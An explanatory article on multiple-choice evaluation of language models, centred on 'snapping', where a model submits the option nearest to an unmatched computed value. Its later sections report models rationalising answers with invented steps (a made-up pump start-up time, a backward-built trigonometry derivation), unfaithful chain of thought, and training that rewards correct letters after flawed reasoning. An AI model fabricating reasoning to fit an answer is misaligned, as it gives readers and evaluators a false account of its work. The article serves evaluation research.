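# When a language model's computed answer matches none of the multiple-choice options

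## How multiple-choice tests of language models are scored

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies to the text it receives. Developers and outside testers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the model picks its answer from a short list. When a question needs calculation, a model sometimes computes a value that is not on the list and then submits the closest listed value. If that value is the right answer, the test marks the response correct even though the model computed a different value. Whether anyone notices depends on what the model is shown and which part of its reply the grading software reads.

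*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army adopted it for mass intelligence testing in 1917, and automatic marking machines later made it cheap enough for wide use in schools and universities. People who test language models like it for much the same reasons. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports that early researchers on machine reading chose it because it allowed automatic grading and resembled a familiar exam. A computer can mark a letter by comparing it with the correct one, but a written answer such as "roughly eighteen litres" has to be interpreted. MMLU, for years the standard benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options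 each. Its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question.

Real users who ask a question, such as how much water a pump delivers, seldom supply answer options. Balepur and colleagues found that multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of the HELM evaluation suite, 71% of the tests OpenAI reported for GPT-4 and 79% of those on one public leaderboard. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations, however, at most 7.2% of the queries asked the model to evaluate or compare answers.

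Those shares describe the tests of a few years ago, and some testers have since moved away from the format. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, removed GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions with four options each) from its headline index in September 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. None of the nine tests now in the index has multiple choice as its response type. But the company still runs GPQA Diamond and two other multiple-choice sets on new models, and research papers still use the format heavily.

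### The parts of an item

A multiple-choice item has a question and a list of options. The key is the option that the test counts as correct. The others are distractors, which a careful item writer chooses so that each one looks right to somebody who has made a particular mistake. Take this item:

> A pump delivers 1.5 litres a minute. How many litres does it deliver in 12 minutes?
>
> A) 8  B) 12  C) 18  D) 27

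The correct answer is 18, and each wrong option results from a particular error. Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8, ignoring the rate gives 12, and applying the rate twice gives 27.

Many errors produce an answer that isn't among the options. Suppose a model misreads the rate as 1.7 litres a minute, multiplies correctly and gets 20.4 litres. The nearest option is C, 18 litres, so the model submits C and earns the point. A second model reads the rate correctly but divides instead of multiplying. Its answer is listed as option A, so it submits A and earns nothing. Both models got the problem wrong, but only the one whose mistake the item writer had foreseen loses the point.

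In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, a multiple-choice item needs only the question text, a list of options and a capital letter marking the correct option, according to the institute's *Solvers* documentation. The software adds the letters A, B, C and D when it shows the options to the model. It can also shuffle the options and update the correct letter to match. The standard scorer doesn't need a worked solution or a note of which mistake each wrong option represents. It could not distinguish the route through 1.7 from the route through 1.5 even if the model's reply showed both in full.

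### With the options and without them

In option mode, the model sees the options and returns a letter. In open-answer mode, it sees only the question and must produce the answer itself. The pump item works well in both because its question makes sense alone. Many other items need their options. For example, a question that begins "Which of the following" is meaningless without its list. When Raman and colleagues screened MMLU-Pro for questions that could stand without options, 7,130 of the 12,032 passed, though some of those had answers too wordy for a program to check. Numerical items are the easiest to convert, and they are also the ones where "closest option" has a plain meaning.

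A tester using option mode has to decide whether the model may write anything before the letter. In one prompt, Raman and colleagues told the model to answer with a single letter and nothing else. Testers can instead let the model write out its reasoning step by step first, which researchers call chain of thought. Reasoning models always do this because their developers trained them to. In Inspect, the tester turns it on with a setting.

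Written reasoning shows the value a model computed, such as 20.4, which a bare letter C would hide. In option mode, it also lets the model use the options as it works. The model can calculate, look at the list, and calculate again if nothing fits. It can also work backwards from an option, trying 18 ÷ 12 to see whether the rate comes out at 1.5. A correct letter may therefore come from a solution, a repaired solution, a check of the candidates or a jump to the nearest number. Open-answer mode rules out most of these routes because it shows no options, so a model that gets 20.4 has to submit that value.

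The format gap is a model's accuracy on a set of problems when it is given answer options, minus its accuracy on the same problems without them. Raman and colleagues measured large gaps for the biggest models they tested, though choosing the option nearest to the computed answer explains only part of these gaps.

### From a written reply to a mark

A model that reasons in writing may produce several pages, and software then has to find the final choice in them, a step called answer extraction. Artificial Analysis instructs the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A" and searches the reply for that pattern. If the search fails, the software tries eight looser patterns in turn, the last being a single capital letter followed by a punctuation mark. It always takes the last match in the reply, so that if the model revises its answer, the revised one is scored.

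*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses a fallback rule that takes the first isolated letter in a reply's final sentence as the answer, and it marks a reply with no readable letter as wrong. A hand check of 200 replies found that the software had extracted the answer correctly from 98.5% of them. Some other grading software assigns an option even to a reply that names none.

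Once the software has its letter, it usually applies number-right scoring, which gives one point if the letter matches the key and zero otherwise. The rest of the reply does not affect the score. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tested six alternative scoring rules on 31 models, criticizes number-right scoring for not distinguishing lucky guesses from real understanding and for giving no credit for partial knowledge. The problem with the pump item is slightly different. The model knew to multiply, so it had partial knowledge and was not exactly guessing, but it computed 20.4 and then received a full point for submitting C, an answer it had not reached.

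Open-answer mode needs a different comparison, because a correct number can take many forms. A grader should accept 18, 18.0 and "18 litres", and it should accept sensible rounding when the exact answer has many decimal places. There is no standard tolerance, which is how far a numerical answer may lie from the reference value and still count as equal to it. Raman and colleagues round the reference value to the precision of the model's answer and then require equality. If the reference value is 18.37, an answer of 18.4 passes, but 18.42 fails because the reference value to two decimal places is still 18.37. On some of its tests, Artificial Analysis uses a second language model to judge whether the answer matches. That model's instructions, which come from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, allow "a small margin of error for numerical problems" without defining "small".

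The choice of tolerance can change which answers earn credit. With a tolerance of 1%, the pump item accepts anything from 17.82 to 18.18, so 20.4 is wrong. With a tolerance of 15%, the upper limit rises to 20.7, and the answer from the misread rate earns full credit even when no options are given. A wide enough tolerance also gives random numbers a chance of being marked correct. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machinery, deliberately sets its numerical margin so that random answers score a quarter on average, the same as blind guesses among four options. In option mode, the tolerance determines whether a computed value counts as being on the list. A model that computes 18.02 through rounding and submits 18 has matched an option by any reasonable standard, while a model that computes 20.4 has not.

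### Correcting for chance

A model that picks letters at random from four options will get about a quarter of them right. Testers who want a score that starts from zero apply a chance correction. With *p* for the raw share of correct answers and *k* for the number of options per item, it is

corrected score = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

When adjusted for random guessing, a raw score of 70% on four-option items becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, or 60%. A perfect score stays at 100%, and random guessing scores zero on average.

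The formula assumes that a model knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With *k* options per item, it should then get *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of the items right, and solving for *s* gives the correction. On a test of 100 four-option items, the model with 70 right would have known 60 answers and guessed at 40, getting 10 of those right. Schoolteachers know the same arithmetic as a penalty for wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, divides the number wrong by one less than the number of options and subtracts the result from the number right, which here gives 70 − 30/3 = 60. The two versions agree as long as the test-taker leaves nothing blank. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found the penalty version in print as early as 1924.

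Benchmarks for language models correct scores for chance in slightly different ways. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* page, written for a public leaderboard, converts a raw 60% on four-option items to 46.67% and sets any score below chance to zero. It sets the chance level for open-answer mathematics at zero because a random reply is unlikely to be right. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, corrects each item separately because the number of options varies. It also allows negative scores, so a wrong letter on a four-option item counts as minus one third.

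All of these versions assume that a model which fails to solve an item guesses blindly among the options. Psychologists who study testing have long doubted this. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the idea that people either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". In the pump item, for example, a pump that delivers more than a litre a minute must deliver more than 12 litres in 12 minutes, which rules out 8 and 12 before any multiplication. Anyone who notices this and guesses at random between 18 and 27 will be right half the time. After the correction, they still earn a third of a point per item on average without working out an answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model can pick the key merely because it is the least implausible option.

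 The name is elimination credit, and the chance correction leaves it in the score.

Frary concludes that a corrected score does not estimate what the same test-taker would get on a fill-in-the-blank test, so correcting an option-mode score for chance does not yield the open-answer score. The correction also does not change how test-takers rank. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated examinees who answered every item and found that exactly the same examinees passed under plain scoring and two penalty rules once the pass marks matched. Because the correction only rescales the scores, two models with the same raw score on the same test get the same corrected score, even if they reached it in different ways.

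For the model that computed 20.4, one chance in four is the wrong figure. If it always submits the nearest option, it submits 18, the key, every time. The model that divided and got 8 submits 8 every time and never picks the key. The correction treats both as blind guessers, which is too lenient for the first and too harsh for the second. Whether such errors cancel out over a whole test depends on which values wrong calculations tend to produce and how the distractors are spaced around the key, and a formula that contains only *p* and *k* includes neither factor.

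## What counts as forcing an answer onto an option

Suppose a model has computed a value *x* for an item with options *o*₁ to *o*ₖ, and the tester allows a tolerance *t*. The value is an unmatched answer if it lies further than *t* from every option on the list:

|*x* − *o*ᵢ| > *t* for every *i* from 1 to *k*

Snapping means submitting a letter for an unmatched answer because that letter's option is the nearest to *x*. If the tolerance is a percentage, *t* is that percentage of the option, so 5% allows 0.9 litres on either side of 18. The model that misread the pump's rate computed 20.4 litres, which is 2.4 litres from option C and further from the others. With a 5% tolerance, that answer is unmatched, and submitting C because it is nearest is snapping.

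Snapping can lead to a wrong option. A model that misreads the rate as 2 litres a minute gets 24 litres, and the nearest option is 27, a distractor. Which option is nearest can also depend on how distance is measured. An answer of 22.2 litres is closer to 18 than to 27 by subtraction, but closer to 27 by ratio. Subtraction seems natural for a few volumes of similar size, while ratios make more sense when the options differ by powers of ten.

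The word "because" is harder to check, since a model could compute 20.4 and then pick C at random. A tester could distinguish the two cases by replacing the 18 on the list with 35. A snapping model that still computed 20.4 would move to 27, while a model guessing at random would not favor 27. Raman and colleagues used a more practical test. They took cases where a model derived a wrong value in open-answer mode but chose the correct option in option mode, and checked whether that option was the closest to the wrong value. However, the two replies come from separate runs, so a model that got 20.4 the first time and properly computed 18 the second time could be mistaken for one that snapped.

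Software can also pick the option. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025), a second model reads the first model's reasoning and is told to pick the "single closest option even if the match is imperfect".

### Open, silent and rationalised snapping

In open snapping, the model writes that its value is not on the list, or that it is taking the closest option. Kim and Jung (2026) give an example from GPT-5-mini in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. The model had to sum an infinite series and correctly got about 1.58198, but Kim and Jung had removed the correct option, 1.581, from the list. The model wrote that the closest choice was 1.618 and submitted it, although its instructions were to abstain if no option was correct.

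The same thing happens with wrong values on ordinary items. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models the same atmospheric science problems with and without the options. When a model's answer without the options was far off, its reply with them often contained the same wrong value, followed by the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model said that its value was not among the options.

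In silent snapping, the model's written working ends at 20.4, and on the next line the model gives C as its answer without comment. A reader can still spot the mismatch by comparing 20.4 with the value of option C, which isn't possible when the model gives only a letter.

In rationalised snapping, the model changes its working until the result leads to one of the options. After computing 20.4 litres, it might add a 1.4-minute start-up time for the pump that isn't in the question. That leaves 10.6 minutes at 1.7 litres a minute, or 18.02 litres, and the model submits C.

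Kim and Jung's other example is less tidy. In everyday terms, the item asks for the smallest group of people that must contain either three who all know one another or two who don't. The answer is 3, which they had again deleted. GPT-5-mini wrote that 3 was not among the choices, mentioned that a related problem has the answer 6, and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6". This reply is both open and rationalised. But the options included 2 and 4, which are both nearer to 3, so the model forced its answer onto an option without snapping in the strict sense. The narrower term is worth keeping because a tester can use the distances between the options to predict which letter a snapping model will submit, but could not have predicted the 6 that way.

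Rationalised snapping is the hardest form to recognise, since the written working may contain no trace of the original value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, including an invented step from 0.8 to 4/5 to 4. An analysis of its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the 4 to produce the 0.8. A planted answer probably influences a model more strongly than a list of options does, so this example shows that models can write such derivations, but not how often they do so on ordinary tests.

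*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found related behaviour in leading models, which sometimes changed their facts between versions of a question to support the answer they favoured. The paper argues that this pattern is too systematic to be explained by rewording affecting which facts a model recalls.

### Other routes to a letter

Rounding, converting units and rewriting a number in an equivalent form don't count as forcing an answer, because the computed answer does match an option. Kim and Jung found an item about a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots, where the answer key gives the ratio as "1:04" and another option is "15:60". If "1:04" means 1:4, both options match the correct ratio, and a model that computes it can choose either without forcing its answer, even though the test gives credit only for "1:04".

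A model can eliminate an option without computing an answer. For example, it can reject 27 litres because the pump would have to deliver more than 2 litres a minute, which contradicts the question. If it rejects 27 litres only because that is too far from its own answer of 20.4, it is snapping to the nearest option and calling it elimination.

A model can also answer by testing each option. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a test of economic reasoning, includes a question about how much extra capital a wallet maker should invest to maximise profit. The options were 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. GPT-4o calculated the profit for each and submitted 0.44, which gave the highest. It never derived its own optimum, so it had no answer that could fail to match the options. The researchers spot-checked correct replies to these profit problems from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of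 them used the same shortcut.

Option-testing resembles snapping when no option passes the test. A model that has misread the pump's rate as 1.7 could divide each option by 12 minutes and get rates of 0.67, 1, 1.5 and 2.25. If it submits C because 1.5 is closest to 1.7, the definition doesn't count this as snapping, because the model never computed a volume. But it made the same misreading as the model that computed 20.4, and it gets the same undeserved point. A tester who cares mainly about inflated scores might reasonably count both cases as snapping.

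Models can also do well without seeing the question, which leaves them nothing to compute. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models of that time only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

The researchers tested three explanations:

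- **Memorisation.** They showed the question with four identical copies of the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. This and two similar tests found no strong sign of memorisation.
- **Cues in the options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately. In several cases, a preference for particular options could not account for the whole result, which suggests that the models were also comparing the options with one another.
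- **Guessing the question.** They had the model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 chose the right option and its invented question was answerable. In 42% of them, the question had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models can also beat chance from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 of them, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got about 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In one reply, a model preferred 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. The model used the options to choose, but it had no computed answer to force onto one of them.

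### Hard cases and the choice of tolerance

Under most rules, an answer of 18.02 litres matches option C, 18 litres, because the difference is only rounding. An answer of 0.018 cubic metres also matches, because it equals 18 litres. A program that compared only the numbers and ignored the units would miss the second match, since 0.018 is far from every option and closest to 8.

Suppose the question asks "approximately how many litres" and the model computes 20.4. "Approximately" allows some error but doesn't specify a tolerance. The value is 13% above 18, so submitting C counts as snapping if the tolerance is 5% or 10%, but not if it is 20%. If the question instead asks which option is closest to the amount delivered, a model that computes 20.4 is following instructions when it submits C, even though it has misread the rate.

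Tests that ask a model to pick an option have little reason to state how close its computed answer must be to count as a match, but applying the rules used to grade open answers shows how much the result can vary. Raman and colleagues round the reference value to the precision of the model's answer. *IntrAgent* (2026), a system for finding information in research papers, instead rounds the answer to the precision of the option, so 1.1111 matches 1.1. *STEER-ME* accepts an answer that is within 2% of the key and closer to it than to any other option. Ran and colleagues use a 5% tolerance and repeat their grading at 10% and 20%.

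| Rule | 18.02 against 18 | 20.4 against 18 | 1.58198 against 1.581 | 1.58198 against 1.618 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the option to the answer's decimals | Unmatched | Unmatched | Unmatched | Unmatched |
| Round the answer to the option's decimals | Matched | Unmatched | Unmatched | Unmatched |
| Within 2%, and no other option closer | Matched | Unmatched | Matched | Unmatched |
| Within 5% | Matched | Unmatched | Matched | Matched |
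| Within 20% | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |

The last two columns come from Kim and Jung's series item. Its key is 1.581, but the true sum rounds to 1.582, so a correct calculation doesn't match the key under either rounding rule. At a 5% tolerance, the same calculation matches both 1.581 and 1.618, so the model that openly took the "closest choice" would not count as snapping. This misclassification suggests that the tolerance should be less than half the gap between neighbouring options, so that no value can match two of them.

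The pump item shows what happens without such a limit. Each of its options is one and a half times the one before, so with a 20% tolerance the accepted ranges meet end to end. Every value from 6.4 to 32.4 litres then matches an option, so no answer in that range can count as snapping.

The last hard case is a model that gets 20.4, which isn't listed, then rereads the question and finds that the rate was 1.5. It recalculates, gets 18 and submits C. This is not snapping, because *x* is the answer the model ends up calculating, and 18 is on the list. The options prompted the model to recheck its work, but the question alone justifies the correction because it gives the rate as 1.5. Adding a start-up time would be a rationalisation, because the question doesn't give one.

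Real replies can be harder to sort. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 replies that had a correct final answer but an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it before concluding. In another seven, a numerical or algebraic error did not affect the requested answer. Neither kind counts as snapping, but the paper's raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning in a pilot, so testers should expect some disputes about whether a passage is repair or rationalisation.

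### Sound and defective items

Most of the mismatches so far have been the model's fault, but a computed answer can also match none of the options because the question is defective, meaning that its answer key is wrong or the correct answer is not listed.

| | Sound item | Defective item |
|---|---|---|
| **Computed answer is right** | It matches the key, so there is nothing to snap. | If the correct answer is missing, the model may snap. If it is listed but the key is wrong, the model submits it and loses the point. |
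| **Computed answer is wrong** | It matches a distractor and loses the point, or it is unmatched and the model may snap to the key or a distractor. | It may match the faulty key, match another option, or be unmatched and lead to snapping. |

Suppose the writer of the pump item changes the rate to 1.6 litres a minute but forgets to update the options. The correct answer is now 19.2 litres, but it isn't listed and the key is still C. A model that computes 19.2 and forces its answer onto 18 earns the point. It arguably deserves that point, but the result makes the item look sound. In open-answer mode with a 5% tolerance, the test would mark 19.2 wrong. If several strong models all gave 19.2, the tester would have good reason to check the item.

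Ran and colleagues audited an existing atmospheric science benchmark and flagged 19 of its 67 question templates as having defective keys. Removing those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points when models had to compute their answers, but by only 2 to 6 points when they could see the options. Models that could see the options evidently often chose the keyed option even when the key was defective. Snapping would produce this result, but so would working backwards from the options, and the accuracy figures alone don't distinguish the two.

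Such faults also occur in widely used tests. Kim and Jung screened 1,237 mathematics items from MMLU-Pro and set aside 47 for problems with the answer key and 72 because another option might also be correct. They excluded items cautiously, so some of the 119 may be sound.

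## Why a model picks an option when none matches

A model that has computed 20.4 litres for the pump item, and finds only 8, 12, 18 and 27 on the list, can check its work, leave the item blank, pick a letter at random or take the nearest option. The case for taking the nearest option has three premises:

1. One of the listed options is correct.
2. A wrong letter costs no more than a blank.
3. An unmatched answer reveals an error, but the correct value is probably somewhere near it.

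If all three hold, the nearest option is the best bet among the letters, and no letter does worse than a blank.

Most benchmarks give no credit for leaving a question blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, give no credit for "I don't know". It also gives a short proof that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

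### The odds on 18

The chance that the nearest option is correct depends on what errors the model tends to make. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model computes 20.4, and each of the options 8, 12, 18 and 27 had a 25% chance of being correct before any calculation. If the correct answer is 18, a small slip could easily produce 20.4, so we assume the probability of that is 0.06. If the correct answer is 27, the slip has to be larger, so we assume 0.02. If it is 8 or 12, we assume 0.01.

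| Correct answer | Chance before | Chance of computing 20.4 | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 10% |
| 12 | 25% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 10% |
| 18 | 25% | 0.06 | 0.0150 | 60% |
| 27 | 25% | 0.02 | 0.0050 | 20% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule by dividing each product by their total, 0.025. The calculation, though wrong, raises the chance of picking the right letter from 25% to 60%. If the model also uses the fact that the pump must deliver more than 12 litres, it can rule out the first two rows, which raises the probability of 18 to 0.06 / 0.08, or 75%.

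The nearest option comes out ahead only because this calculation treats misreading a digit, which leaves the answer close to the truth, as more likely than errors that move it far away. The calculation does not include distance itself.

Some common errors do move the computed value far from the correct answer. If the correct answer is 18 litres, a model that misplaces a decimal point gets 180. The nearest option is then 27, but 180 is much more likely to come from a factor-of-ten error on 18 than from any error on 27. Sign errors cause the same problem. If the options for a temperature change are −18, −4, 5 and 15 degrees and the correct answer is −18, a model that drops the minus sign computes 18 and picks 15 because it is nearest. A careful test-taker would look for an option that a common error could turn into the computed value, and would take the nearest one only if they couldn't think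 of such an error.

Some items are defective because none of their options is correct. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, an unmatched answer is more likely to come from a defective item. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of items omit the correct answer and that a model's answers to these items never match an option. If a weak model also computes an unmatched wrong value on 30% of the sound items, the chance that an unmatched answer is due to a defective item is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.30), or about 12%. For a strong model that does this on only 2% of sound items, the chance is about 68%, so it has good reason to trust its own answer over the list.

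A model whose answer matches none of the options may still have reason to submit a letter, because matching the answer key earns a point even if the key is wrong. The model only has to assume that some listed option earns credit, whereas using the options to tell somebody how much water the pump delivers would require assuming that one of them is correct.

The argument also leaves out checking. A person in an exam may have no time left to recalculate, but a model can usually rework the problem with some extra computing. If it finds the misread rate, it can replace a guess that has a 60% chance of being right with a correct solution. Choosing the nearest option at the first mismatch is therefore a poor test-taking strategy even when all three premises hold.

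### When a blank is the better choice

Suppose that a correct letter earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong letter loses *c* points. If *p* is the chance that the letter is right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The expected score from answering is positive when *p* exceeds the answering threshold, *c* / (1 + *c*). The classical four-option penalty of 1/3 puts the threshold at 25%, so a model with a 60% chance on option C gains an average of 0.60 − 0.40/3, or about 0.47 points, by submitting it. At a penalty of 1.5, the same model breaks even. At a penalty of 2, the threshold is 67% and submitting C loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should leave the item blank.

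*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses a more general version in which refusing can also earn or lose points. A test-taker should then answer when *p* exceeds (refusal score − wrong score) / (correct score − wrong score).

A tester can also start from the threshold. To make a model answer only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty has to be *t* / (1 − *t*). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes writing both numbers into the prompt, much as the instructions for India's JEE engineering entrance exam and the older American SAT told candidates what a wrong answer would cost. (The paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

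Language models mostly don't abstain when a rational test-taker would. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The penalty went up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found much the same on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Models kept answering almost every question even as the penalty rose to levels that called for widespread abstention.

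The evidence is mixed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reviews earlier work in which leading models refused more often as the stakes rose, though not in the way that would have maximised their scores. Moon's own experiment used short-answer questions and 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037.

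None of those experiments involved unmatched answers. Kim and Jung came closer with their items that had the correct option deleted. They set the stated penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 points and counted how often models still chose a listed option on items they had reliably solved before the deletion. For GPT-5-mini the rates were 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2%, and the rates for the other five models changed about as little.

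A model that followed the scoring rule perfectly would also produce these flat rates, as long as it believed that the list probably contained the answer. The rates look like indifference to penalties, but the rule was lenient. A correct answer earned 4 points, so the threshold for submitting an option was *c* / (4 + *c*), or 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties. A model that gave its nearest option a 60% chance of being correct should have submitted it under all three.

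Telling GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash that all the options might be wrong reduced forced choices more than increasing the penalty for an error did. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, they forced a choice on 23.5% and 31.2% of these items, respectively. When it also told them to abstain if none of the choices was correct, the rates fell to 12.8% and 9.1%.

### What training rewards

If models barely respond to a stated penalty, they probably aren't working out the expected score when they pick an option that doesn't match their answer. The habit more likely comes from training. Developers improve reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several replies to a question, a program checks the final answers, and the training software makes the rewarded replies more likely. On a multiple-choice question, the program usually checks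 only the letter.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to the pump item. Three compute 18 and submit C. Two compute 20.4 and also submit C. One computes 20.4 and reports that no option matches, and two divide, get 8 and submit A. The five replies ending in C get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.625. A common training method called GRPO compares each reply's reward with that average. The two replies that computed 20.4 but submitted C score 0.375 above it, the same as the correct solutions, so training makes the model more likely to write replies like them. The reply that reported the mismatch scores 0.625 below the average, as do the two that divided.

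Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward for a correct letter after flawed reasoning a spurious reward. They model the chance of hitting the key after flawed reasoning as

(1 − *g*)*s* + *g*/*k*

Here *g* is the weight of random guessing, *k* is the number of options, and *s* is the model's systematic preference for the key despite its flawed reasoning. Adding options shrinks only the guessing term. A model that always snaps to the nearest option doesn't guess at random, so *g* is zero and only *s* remains. If the model computes 20.4 and picks 18, adding six options would change its choice only if one of them were closer to 20.4 than 18 is.

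In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that rewarding a model for the letter it picks changes its behaviour. They trained two small models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested them with and without options before and after training.

| Model and test | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without options | Format gap |
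|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMMU | 46.6% → 50.9% | 11.8% → 11.6% | 34.8 → 39.3 points |
| 7B, MMMU | 51.6% → 56.4% | 21.4% → 17.1% | 30.2 → 39.3 points |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5% → 47.4% | 21.1% → 20.4% | 18.4 → 27.0 points |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 53.4% → 53.6% | 27.6% → 27.0% | 25.8 → 26.6 points |

The format gap grew in all four rows, though it grew too little in the last to mean much. Liu and colleagues conclude that this training hurts open-answer performance. In this table, that conclusion depends heavily on the 7B model's MMMU result, since the other three open-answer scores fell by less than a point. In all four rows, whatever the models gained with options did not carry over to questions without them.

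A second comparison strengthens the case. The team trained the same models on multiple-choice items that their system, ReVeL, had rewritten as open questions. They then tested the models from before and after each kind of training on four benchmarks. The 7B model averaged 28.5% on open questions before training, 24.7% after training on multiple-choice items and 34.0% after training on rewritten ones. Its multiple-choice average was about the same after either kind of training (47.8% and 46.8%). The 3B model showed the same pattern.

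According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them to open-ended ones, because options make it easier to hit the correct answer by chance. Their concern was lucky answers in general, and choosing the option nearest the computed answer would be at most one case of this.

Guo and colleagues think developers can keep the format if the distractors are good. They trained models on questions cut down to two options, where a blind guess is right half the time, and tested them on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% when the distractor in training was the wrong option it was most likely to choose, and 39.9% when it was the one it was least likely to choose. Training on all ten options gave 50.1%. But the test was multiple-choice, so it didn't measure whether accuracy without options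 also improved, and Liu and colleagues found that this accuracy was damaged.

The training experiments don't show how much of this is snapping, because they recorded letters and scores but not whether a chosen option was the nearest one to a value the model had computed. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about an actress's date of birth, in which the model guesses badly rather than snapping. It rejects several dates in June and July as "too close to the New Year", yet arrives at the correct date and would earn a reward for it. Raman and colleagues did observe snapping. In their study, reasoning models chose the nearest option in about 23% of the cases that the models got right with options and wrong without. However, the study did not compare models before and after training on letters. Given how the reward works in the eight replies above, such training plausibly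 strengthens snapping, but these studies don't demonstrate it. Counting nearest-option choices on numerical items before and after a training run would test this fairly directly.

Changing the reward during training affects how readily a model submits an answer it is unsure of. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without answer options, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for an error. Raising the deduction from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. But on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a deduction of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. Still, a penalty applied during training evidently affects the model's behavior in a way that a penalty mentioned in the prompt usually does not.

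### Is it dishonest?

A student who calculates 20.4, finds no such option and circles C is not being dishonest, because a circled letter is understood to mean "this is my choice", not "I calculated this". Rules that don't penalise guessing encourage it. Balepur and colleagues make the related point that when models answer from the options alone, many of their strategies resemble the informed guesses of students with partial knowledge, and only some are shallow tricks.

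A model that writes "my result is 20.4, which is not listed, so I choose the closest option, C" is, if anything, more open than the student, who usually leaves no such note. Anyone who reads the reply can judge how much to trust the answer. The note does not make the score more accurate, but that is a fault in the test. A model that computes 20.4 and submits C without comment is harder to defend because, although it has said nothing false, a hurried reader will assume the calculation supports the answer.

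Inventing a start-up time for the pump is different, because the reply then contains a false statement about the problem and presents the answer as the result of a derivation that did not produce it. Whether a language model can intend to deceive is disputed, but the reader ends up with a false belief either way. A student who did this in an exam that gave marks for method would be cheating.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use a harsher word, "hacking", for correct answers that a model reaches by guessing or searching when the problem calls for a derivation. The label describes what a solution fails to demonstrate, so it applies even when the model is open about guessing, as when one model in their study wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed". They don't count eliminating listed options as hacking, so their rates provide little evidence about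 snapping.

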